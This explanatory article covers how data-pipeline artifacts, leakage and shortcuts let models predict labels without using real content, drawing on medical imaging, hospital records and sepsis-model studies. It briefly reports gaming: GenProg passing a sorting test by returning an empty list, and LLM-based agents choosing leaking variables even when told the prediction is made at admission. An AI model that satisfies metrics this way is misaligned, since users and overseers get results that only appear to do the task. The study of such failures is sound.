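# Non-Content Signals in Data Pipelines and How Models Exploit Them

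## What a data pipeline is and how it can give away the answer

A data pipeline is the series of steps that leads from a measurement to a working model. People capture the data, store them, label them, convert the files into a form a learning program can use, split them into training and test sets, and then train and evaluate the model. Each step can leave traces. When a trace correlates with the label, a model can predict the label from the trace and make little or no use of what the data depict. A trace that predicts the label but comes from how people made or handled the data is a non-content signal.

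A small example comes from digital evolution, in which a program copies, mutates and selects simulated organisms over many generations. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) tried to evolve neural networks that could learn, within one simulated lifetime, which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. A network received a reward or a punishment after eating, and the researchers kept changing which foods were poisonous so that evolution could not build in the answer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that an early version of the experiment produced networks that scored very well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of their input, including which food was in front of them. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network needed only to reverse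 its last reward, eating one item and skipping the next. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order, and in the published design each organism meets the four foods of a season in a new random order every day.

In the faulty version, the procedure for presenting the items gave away the answer. Each item was still correct, since nutritious food brought a reward and poison brought a punishment, as intended.

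Similar mistakes get into published science. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list last updated in May 2024, includes 41 papers from 30 fields that document leakage, meaning the use of information that a model could not legitimately have when making a real prediction. The errors affect 648 papers. The list gives an idea of how often a pipeline goes wrong without its builders noticing, though not all of the errors involve non-content signals. Many of the affected studies never separated training from test data.

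### One chest X-ray, step by step

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe the route of an image in enough detail to follow it in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*.

A medical imaging pipeline starts at the scanner. Machines from different makers process images differently, and radiology technicians often place a small metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. Both leave traces in the pixels. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards used portable scanners from one manufacturer, and the emergency department used scanners from another, whose images the archive stored with black and white inverted. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning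 model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network that told the two departments' images apart without error. They noticed the differences only after inspecting images by hand. Pneumonia was more common among ward patients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%), so the scanner's effect on the image carried some information about the disease. The device can matter more than the hospital. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* found that networks for recognizing COVID-19 worked across institutions, but not across devices with different types of response function, the curve by which a detector turns radiation into grey levels.

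Some machines also write text directly into the image, such as the patient's orientation, the time, or even a name, permanently replacing the original pixels. For the Boston collection, software blacked out names and dates but kept text that a radiologist might need. When reviewers checked 6,900 images by eye, they still found markings like "MICU" (medical intensive care unit), which indicates that the patient is very ill, whatever the lungs look like.

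The scanner then sends the image to the hospital's archive in DICOM, radiology's standard file format, which combines the pixels with a header of descriptive fields. One field names the examination, which can reveal part of a patient's treatment before anyone opens the image. About a third of the Boston images are labeled "CHEST (PORTABLE AP)", and a small number are named for the placement of a line or tube. The header also gives the image's width and height. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found a public mammography collection in which no image size occurred in both the normal and the suspicious class. In their copy of the collection, a classifier given only the dimensions ranked every suspicious image above every normal one.

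The Boston curators gave each patient and each study a random eight-digit number, shifted each patient's dates, and filed the images in folders named after the patient number. They did this for privacy, but random numbers also hide the order in which patients came in. Other collections number their patients in a meaningful order. In one that Toufah and colleagues examined, patients with the same diagnosis are listed in long runs, so a patient's serial number is almost enough to identify the diagnosis.

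The image still needs a label. A radiologist had written a report on each study, but there were hundreds of thousands of reports, too many to label by hand. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, therefore used two programs that search each report for a finding and classify it as affirmed, denied or uncertain. In a sample of 687 reports that a radiologist had labelled by hand, the programs identified only 71% and 74% of the cases in which the report ruled out pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that is labelled "Pneumonia" even though it concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The label is a program's interpretation of the report, which is itself a radiologist's interpretation of the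 image.

Preprocessing prepares the file for training. For the Boston collection, this meant rescaling the pixel values to a range from 0 to 255, inverting images where necessary, spreading the grey levels evenly to raise the contrast, and compressing the result as a JPEG. People who train models usually also shrink the images to a single size; Zech and colleagues reduced theirs to 224 by 224 pixels. The resized images still differ, because a large image that has lost most of its pixels has a different fine texture from one that was small to begin with. In the mammography collection where image sizes gave away the class, Toufah and colleagues could still separate the classes fairly well after resizing, using four simple measures of texture and contrast.

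Most image models never receive the header. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, an audit of brain-tumour scans, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) explain that a network works on decoded pixels at a fixed size, so it receives neither the file size nor the header fields. It can still use traces left in the pixels, such as the effects of interpolation, the overall brightness and the framing. A header that predicts the diagnosis therefore suggests that the classes came by different routes, but it does not prove that a given network has exploited the difference.

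The last step before training is to split the images into a training set and a test set. Patients often have several X-rays, so assigning images at random will put some patients' images in both sets. A model could then score well on a test image by matching it to a patient whose diagnosis was in the training data. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), a network judged correctly in 95.55% of cases whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. The Boston collection comes with a split that keeps each patient's studies together. The brain-tumour collections were not split by patient, and 95.5% of the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient came from someone who also had images in the training set.

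An acquisition artifact is a trace of the device, site, setting or procedure used to capture the data, such as the metal token. A storage artifact is a trace of how someone filed the records, such as image dimensions, patient numbers, folders or the order of the records. A preprocessing artifact is a trace or bias that a transformation introduces, such as the texture that resizing or compression leaves.

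### Training, testing and the AUC

The models discussed so far learn by supervised training. The learning program receives pairs (x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂) and so on, where each x is an input, here an X-ray, and each u is its label. It then adjusts the parameters θ of a function h_θ to bring the outputs h_θ(x) as close as possible to the labels, according to some numerical measure of error. A model with millions of parameters may memorize the training pairs, so its builders keep part of the data, the test set, out of training and use it to judge the model.

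A common way to score the result is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model scores five X-rays. The two patients with pneumonia get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three without it get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with pneumonia has the higher score in five of them, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

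AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still give misleading probabilities. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of a medical image model. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.905 for enlarged hearts, but their probabilities were overconfident.

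A model can also get a good AUC without any information about the lungs. Suppose hospitals A and B have four patients each, and three patients at A and one at B have pneumonia. There are 16 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. A rule that scores everyone at A as 1 and everyone at B as 0 ranks nine of these pairs correctly and one wrongly. The other six are ties, which count half, so the AUC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75. Zech and colleagues did the same calculation with real data from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

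A test set is usually made by splitting one collection at random, and such a test set cannot expose a rule that works throughout the collection for the wrong reason. Both parts keep the collection's regularities. If a certain scanner is associated with pneumonia in the training images, it is associated with pneumonia to about the same degree in the test images, so a rule that relies on the scanner will do about as well on both. The test set does expose memorization, because memorized answers don't help with new images.

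*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than chance, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all score equally well on a test set arranged like the training data, and nothing in the training data shows which rule the researchers intended.

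The pneumonia model behaved similarly. Zech and colleagues trained it on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and kept each patient on one side of the split, so the test was sound by the usual standards. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. That drop is hard to interpret by itself, because the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia and consisted entirely of outpatients. Scoring the two original hospitals separately was more informative, with the same model reaching 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Identifying the hospital doesn't help distinguish patients within it, and much of the model's apparent skill disappeared in these separate tests.

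### Data, labels and metric as a specification

In one sense, such a model did what its builders asked, though it would be natural to say that it failed at its task. Programmers of conventional software write a specification, which states what the system should do, and then write instructions to match it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers who work on safety-critical systems, notes that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine the behaviour of a conventional one. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) describes the dataset as, to some extent, an "explicit, or enumerated, version" of the specification: a long list of inputs, each with the output that the system should give.

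The builders want the learner to find signs of pneumonia in the lungs, but they specify that task only through images, labels and a metric. The images determine which cases the learner is given, the labels fix the right answer for each, and the metric determines what counts as doing well. Anything the builders wanted but did not express through these three has no influence on the result.

A specification fails when a system can satisfy it without doing what its builders wanted. The metric alone can cause this. Lehman and colleagues describe how GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, handled a broken sorting routine. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the routine return an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order.

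The fault behind non-content signals usually lies in a pattern across the data, so checking records one at a time will not find it. Every star in the toy dataset was labelled correctly, but a model can still score well by learning the wrong rule from perfectly labelled data. Boston's labels needed improvement, but better labels would not have fixed the pneumonia model. The remedy is to change the data so that the wrong rule no longer works. Ellefsen and colleagues could do that by shuffling the food. It is seldom that easy in hospitals, where doctors order a portable X-ray because the patient is too ill to travel to the radiology department, so the link between scanner and disease exists before anyone collects the data.

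## When a predictive signal is leakage and when it is evidence

Portable scanner use is linked to severe illness, so it is useful evidence for predicting which patients will die. Relying on it is a mistake when a model is supposed to find pneumonia in the lungs. Researchers' terms for such mistakes overlap, so it helps to define them before looking at hard cases.

### Five overlapping terms

Leakage is the use of information that a model could not legitimately have when making a real prediction, and it can happen in training or in evaluation. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails at the intended task once conditions change. A confounder is a variable associated with both the input and the label, so a model can use it to predict the label. A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of records that comes from capturing or processing them differently,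 for example on different machines or days. Test-set contamination means that the training data also contains test cases or near copies of them.

A shortcut is something a model has learned, whereas confounders and batch effects exist in the data whether or not any model uses them. Contamination is always a form of leakage, because nobody has the answer to a real case in advance, but leakage takes many other forms. For any two of the five terms, the table includes a case that fits only one of them.

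| Case | Leakage | Shortcut | Confounder | Batch effect | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers fill in missing values with averages that include the test records | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A program passes a sorting test by returning an empty list | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Older patients' X-rays look different, and older patients are ill more often | No | No | Yes | No | No |
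| Two scanners give different textures, but disease is equally common on both | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A test image is also in the training set | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| A model detects pneumonia by recognizing the scanner of the hospital with more cases | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first case, the model may have learned the rule its builders wanted, and only its score is too high. In the last case, the score may accurately measure the model's performance at those hospitals, but the model has learned the wrong rule.

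### What counts as legitimate

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the target, the quantity to predict, that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". It cites controversies over two public prediction contests, in 2010 and 2011, as evidence that the problem was still current. The criterion is whether the information is legitimately available for the prediction, not whether it is accurate. A model that explains last year's hospital costs can use an accurate discharge summary, but a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die cannot, because the summary has not been written yet.

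Often a predictive signal is leakage because it isn't available when the prediction is made, and a formula can test for this. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of automated checks for clinical prediction models, gives each task a prediction time t_pred and each input j a time t_j at which it becomes available. The input's availability A_j is 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred and 0 otherwise, and a model fails the check if it uses any input with A_j = 0. An input calculated from others takes the lowest availability among its sources, so a "risk score" based on age (1) and length of stay (0) gets min(1, 0) = 0, whatever its name. The check rejects any calculated input whose sources haven't been declared.

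Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use a broader definition. For them, leakage is a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. They distinguish eight types:

- The researchers have no separate test set.
- They preprocess training and test data together. If they make extra copies of rare cases before splitting the data, for instance, copies of one case can end up on both sides.
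- They use the whole dataset, test cases included, to choose the input variables.
- The dataset contains duplicates, which the split then separates.
- The model uses an illegitimate feature. One study predicted hypertension from several variables that included the use of drugs against hypertension.
- A model meant to predict the future is tested on data older than some of its training data.
- Training and test cases depend on each other, as when both sets contain tissue images from the same patients.
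- The test set is a biased sample. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey found 22 papers from 17 fields that documented errors affecting 294 studies (the preprint gave 329). All 22 reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound because most of these reviews checked only the text of each study, not its code or data. When they reanalyzed research on predicting civil wars and corrected the leakage, the supposed advantage of complex models disappeared.

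Illegitimate features are the only type of leakage that requires expert knowledge of the subject in each case, so Kapoor and Narayanan do not subdivide it. Only seven of the 41 entries in Princeton University's running list mention this type. It may be rarer than a missing test set, but it is also harder for people outside the field to notice.

Kapoor and Narayanan count the pneumonia model from Mount Sinai and the NIH as a case of leakage through a biased test sample, because testing it at the original hospitals cannot support a claim about other hospitals. Under the narrower definition, the model relies on a shortcut rather than leakage, because every new image already contains the scanner's traces when it reaches the model.

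The definitions suggest asking whether a predictive signal is available at the time of prediction, whether it is stable across places and times, and whether it supports the researchers' claim. The last question matters because the same test can be sound for one claim and unsound for another. Kapoor and Narayanan allow training and test cases to depend on each other if the claim is about data with the same dependence. For example, testing a model on patients from its training set is wrong if the model is meant for new patients, but it can be right if the model will only monitor those same patients.

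### Diagnostic codes

Hospital records make it hard to tell whether a signal was available at the time of prediction. In the record a researcher downloads, the diagnoses from a hospital stay appear as International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes beside the patient's age and first blood tests. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that professional coders usually assign these codes after discharge, for billing. The codes also don't include the time of diagnosis.

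*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 40.2% of published models that predict an outcome of a hospital stay used ICD codes as inputs. In its own study of 180,640 patients, models trained on the codes predicted death in hospital very accurately. The most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care encounters, which come too late for a useful prediction.

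Some records mark which diagnoses were present on admission. Bao and colleagues accept these as inputs and reject diagnoses that arose later. This is a compromise, since doctors may take days to recognize a disease the patient already had on arrival, and clinical experts have not yet independently checked the LeakBench rules. MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records, has no such marker, so *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) excluded diagnosis codes altogether when it used the database to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours. Its audit also found that the previous version of the model had mistakenly been given each patient's total length of stay. Nobody knows that number until discharge, and longer stays are associated with death.

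Such errors can be hard to see in the AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve is more sensitive when deaths are rare, because it reflects how many of a model's alarms are correct as it finds more of the cases. In an earlier analysis of hospital deaths that Bao and colleagues cite, adding the leaking variables raised this area from 0.242 to 0.444. In Bao and colleagues' own experiments, the leaks consistently added less to the AUC than to this area.

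Any procedure that chooses inputs by score will tend to pick leaking variables. Bao and colleagues tried a simple algorithm that keeps adding whichever input most improves the score, and it selected leaking variables. AI agents built on two current language models, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra, also selected them in 10 of 10 runs each. When the instructions stated that the prediction had to be made at admission, neither did so in any of 10 runs. Under that instruction, two older models still used a leaking variable, DeepSeek-chat in nine of 10 runs and GPT-4o in four. Renaming the variables did not change what the agents selected.

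A code can also be available when the prediction is made and still be possible leakage. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* tested its models without four codes, among them swelling and difficulty swallowing, that may come from the diagnostic work-up for the cancer. The best model's concordance index, a version of the AUC for time-to-event data, fell from 0.916 to 0.882. The codes may be early symptoms, which a risk model ought to use, or signs that a doctor already suspected cancer.

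An input can be available at prediction time and still leak the label. *Label leakage unmasked* examines public autism screening datasets in which the label comes from a questionnaire score. Many models receive the answers to that questionnaire as inputs. A model that uses them only reconstructs the scoring rule, so its accuracy cannot show that it has found an independent sign of autism.

### The timing of laboratory tests

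The time of a laboratory order is available as soon as a doctor places it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well this time predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals within one year, and checked who was alive three years after that year ended. For each kind of test, they compared a model based on the result with one based on the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of that kind. All the models also included age, sex and race.

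Whether a doctor ordered a test, regardless of its result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 kinds of test. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely for 22, such as cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine checkups. To compare timing with results, the researchers built models for 210 tests that patients had taken at least twice. For 36 of these, neither the timing nor the result improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the other 174, or 68%.

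Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 am order is a bad sign even when the result is normal. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of the effect of the hour.

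The timing of a test predicts survival well but is poor evidence about biology. Agniel and colleagues point out that no doctor would delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival. Other researchers have treated such signals as evidence about biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, reports that scientists at first attributed a 24-hour pattern in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced the pattern at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

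The timing of tests is also unlikely to be stable. Staff routinely draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds three to four hours later. If a hospital moved its rounds to the afternoon, its test times would shift even if its patients' health stayed the same. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their data might work only at the two hospitals they studied, and that such models need updating as practice changes.

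### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three independent studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

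Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's authors says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which do not show precisely when sepsis begins.

The result also depends heavily on which predictions count. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. For each patient, they took the model's highest score up to each of three cutoffs. The third cutoff was the first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis, whether for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They also trained a simple baseline model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving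 out doctors' orders.

| Predictions included | AUC, Epic model | Sepsis cases flagged by Epic model | AUC, baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | not reported |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Only before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered something on the list before the patient met the formal criteria. A test that counts only predictions made before the criteria were met therefore still includes many made after a doctor had acted. The Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its accuracy may have come from the doctors' decisions.

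Reliance on the doctors does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions are also harder and use less information. Patients had a median of 22 orders before treatment, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. The baseline model had no access to orders and still lost 0.09. The Epic model lost 0.15, so if the two models are otherwise comparable, reliance on the doctors could explain roughly 0.06 of its loss.

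Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, even though an antibiotic order is already in the record when the model makes its next prediction. The signal counts as leakage because of what the model was claimed to do. Hospitals bought it to warn doctors about sepsis they had not yet noticed, and it did no better than chance at that.

Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each tuned the model to their own past data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognizing sepsis. On this evidence, the new model does much more than repeat doctors' suspicions.

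The label still depends on doctors, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. Patients whom nobody treated for sepsis do not count as cases. The model was already sending alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that define a case. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the model was introduced, so a large effect is less likely.

The method used to evaluate a model can also introduce leakage. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, where doctors could not see its scores. They used a common method that takes one score per patient: the highest from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave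 an AUC of 0.86. Nobody can select scores this way in a working hospital, because it requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin. Patients without sepsis also tended to stay only a few hours, which left less time for a false alarm.

When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62. False alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Their hospitals had tuned the model locally and the Boston hospitals had not, which may explain some of the difference.

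### For and against using process signals

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating the traces of hospital routine as noise. A test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record. For 127 of the 210 tests, timing and result together predicted survival better than either did alone. Insurance databases often lack test results, but a short interval between repeat tests could help researchers guess which results were abnormal. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths on its own wards has little reason to discard the timing data.

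A doctor at the bedside gains much less from it. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the 2024 sepsis study, said in a news release that the team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). An alert based on that suspicion mostly goes to clinicians who already suspect sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that several organizations had published evidence that the model benefits patients. Both could be right, since an alert might speed up treatment that a colleague has already begun, but that is a different benefit from early detection.

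Process signals also reflect inequalities in care. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for studying whether intensive-care staff measure some demographic groups more often than others. If they do, a model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of illness will underestimate the risk of patients whom staff measure too rarely.

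Researchers can keep these signals and still find out how much a model depends on them. For example, doctors test sicker patients more often, so *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports separately how much the pattern of measurement contributes to its model's predictions.

### Patient age

Unlike the choice of scanner, age describes the patient rather than the hospital's routine, though neither is a finding in the lungs. The event-graph study removed length of stay from its model but kept age and sex, which are available on arrival.

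Age is also related to disease, regardless of anyone's schedule. In the Boston sepsis data, 0.7% of hospitalizations involved sepsis among patients under 34, compared with 7.0% among patients over 69. The strength of such a relationship varies with the population, and poor sampling can make it spurious. If a collection took its healthy X-rays from a children's hospital and its pneumonia cases from adult wards, age would predict the label almost perfectly within that collection and badly anywhere else.

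A model that estimates a patient's risk can therefore use age openly. But a good overall AUC doesn't show that a model can detect disease in an X-ray, because the model might be estimating the patient's age from the image and ranking patients by that. Testing within age groups, like testing the two pneumonia hospitals separately, removes much of this advantage. Tuttle and colleagues, for example, found an AUC of 0.86 for all patients but only 0.75 for those over 69, who accounted for 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. Agniel and colleagues included age in every model they compared, so they measured only what a laboratory test added beyond age.

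## Why models learn signals that carry no content

A model can rely on an artifact even when its training has worked perfectly. A calculation with two cues shows why this happens and when the model should favor the other cue. Even in those cases, real networks sometimes rely on the artifact.

### The best classifier for two cues

Suppose half of the X-rays in a collection show pneumonia, and each image contains two yes-or-no cues. The content cue, a shadow in the lungs, matches the diagnosis in 80% of the images, and the artifact, a texture left by the scanner, matches it in 99%. The cues are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the same diagnosis, one cue gives no information about the other.

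The best possible classifier weighs each cue by its log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p has the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which counts for or against pneumonia depending on what the cue indicates. The content cue gets ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and the artifact gets ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. The classifier predicts pneumonia when the total is above zero. If the cues disagree, the artifact outweighs the content by 3.21, so the prediction always follows the artifact. Out of 1,000 images, the cues are right this often:

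| | Artifact right | Artifact wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Content right | 792 | 8 |
| Content wrong | 198 | 2 |

A classifier that relies on the texture gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, while one that relies on the shadow in the lungs gets 800 right. A random test set from the same collection has the same proportions, so the texture-based classifier scores 99% on it. At a hospital where the texture is equally common in sick and healthy patients, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the classifier that relies on the shadow would still score 80%.

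If the artifact is right only 70% of the time, its weight is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. This is less than the content's weight of 1.39, so the classifier always follows the content and is 80% accurate at both hospitals. The artifact still affects the classifier's confidence, which is 90% when the cues agree and 63% when they disagree. At the hospital where the artifact is uninformative, that confidence should be 80% in both cases.

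Real artifacts can be stronger evidence for a label than the content is. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, learning that an image came from Mount Sinai instead of the NIH raises the log-odds of pneumonia by 3.76, compared with 2.77 for learning that the shadow in this example is present instead of absent.

### Why a less predictive artifact can win

The best classifier gives each cue the weight that its accuracy justifies, but trained networks often do not. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias with artificial data. It defined a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes.

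In one dataset, a single cut along one feature classified 95% of cases correctly. Each of the other features was more complex: it could classify every case correctly, but only with six cuts, because the classes alternated in seven bands. Networks of six different sizes all scored about 95% on test data. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values among the cases, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

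Models also learn these signals because of their availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish availability from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They generated data from two features and made one more available by multiplying its values. Even an optimal classifier should make some use of a second predictive feature, so they measured bias as how much more the network relied on that feature than the optimal classifier did.

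Networks relied too much on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was 64 times larger than a content feature that was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut even more. Purely linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, a standard image network also relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the circle's color was less predictive.

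Many pipeline artifacts should be highly available by this account, because compression and a scanner's grey levels affect the whole image, while a patch of pneumonia may occupy a small part of it. Availability also depends partly on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased. Theorists have also begun to prove such preferences for specific problems. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) does so for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method.

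Sometimes the data favor neither rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model has to use a spurious cue. The 99% artifact is a structural conflict, so every well-trained model should have the same defect. The stars-and-moons example from Geirhos and colleagues is underspecified, because shape and position both predict the label perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues trained models on images, text and medical records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The models had nearly the same test scores but behaved differently under changed conditions.

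Language models have a similar problem in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training examples show that a behavior should occur but seldom show where it should stop. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each answered by rejecting the premise. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained models without those examples, or with added questions whose premises were true, the models denied fewer true facts.

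### Compression and camera traces in 47 encoders

Ordinary photographs contain artifacts that people don't notice. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tests 47 visual encoders for traces of these artifacts. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to classify or search for images. Of the 47, 24 had learned to match images with captions, 11 had learned from object labels, and 12 from images alone.

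Ramos and colleagues compressed each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with one of six JPEG settings chosen at random. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives only an encoder's embedding of the image, to identify the setting. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. With embeddings from the best caption-trained encoders, the probe was right more than 80% of the time. It did as well at identifying sharpening and resizing settings, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

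Cameras were harder to test because people photograph different subjects with different equipment, so a probe might identify the camera from the subject. Ramos and colleagues masked the central 90% of each photograph, which reduced the encoders' accuracy at recognizing objects almost to chance. They also kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the train-test split. With only the border visible, probes on most of the caption-trained encoders could still tell smartphone pictures from others more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

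A probe can show that an embedding contains information, but not that the information affects anything else. Ramos and colleagues tested for such an effect by classifying each image according to its nearest neighbors in the embedding space. In the same-label test, images of the same kind of object as the test image shared its compression setting, and all other images had a different one. In the opposite-label test, images of the same kind of object had a different setting, and all other images shared the test image's setting. The objects were the same in both tests, so any difference in accuracy had to come from compression.

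Encoders trained on captions were affected most, and those trained on images alone were affected least. In one example, four of an image's ten nearest neighbors showed the right kind of object when all images had the same compression. The number rose to eight in the same-label test and fell to two in the opposite-label test. Both tests use extreme arrangements, however, and random compression settings typically reduced accuracy only slightly.

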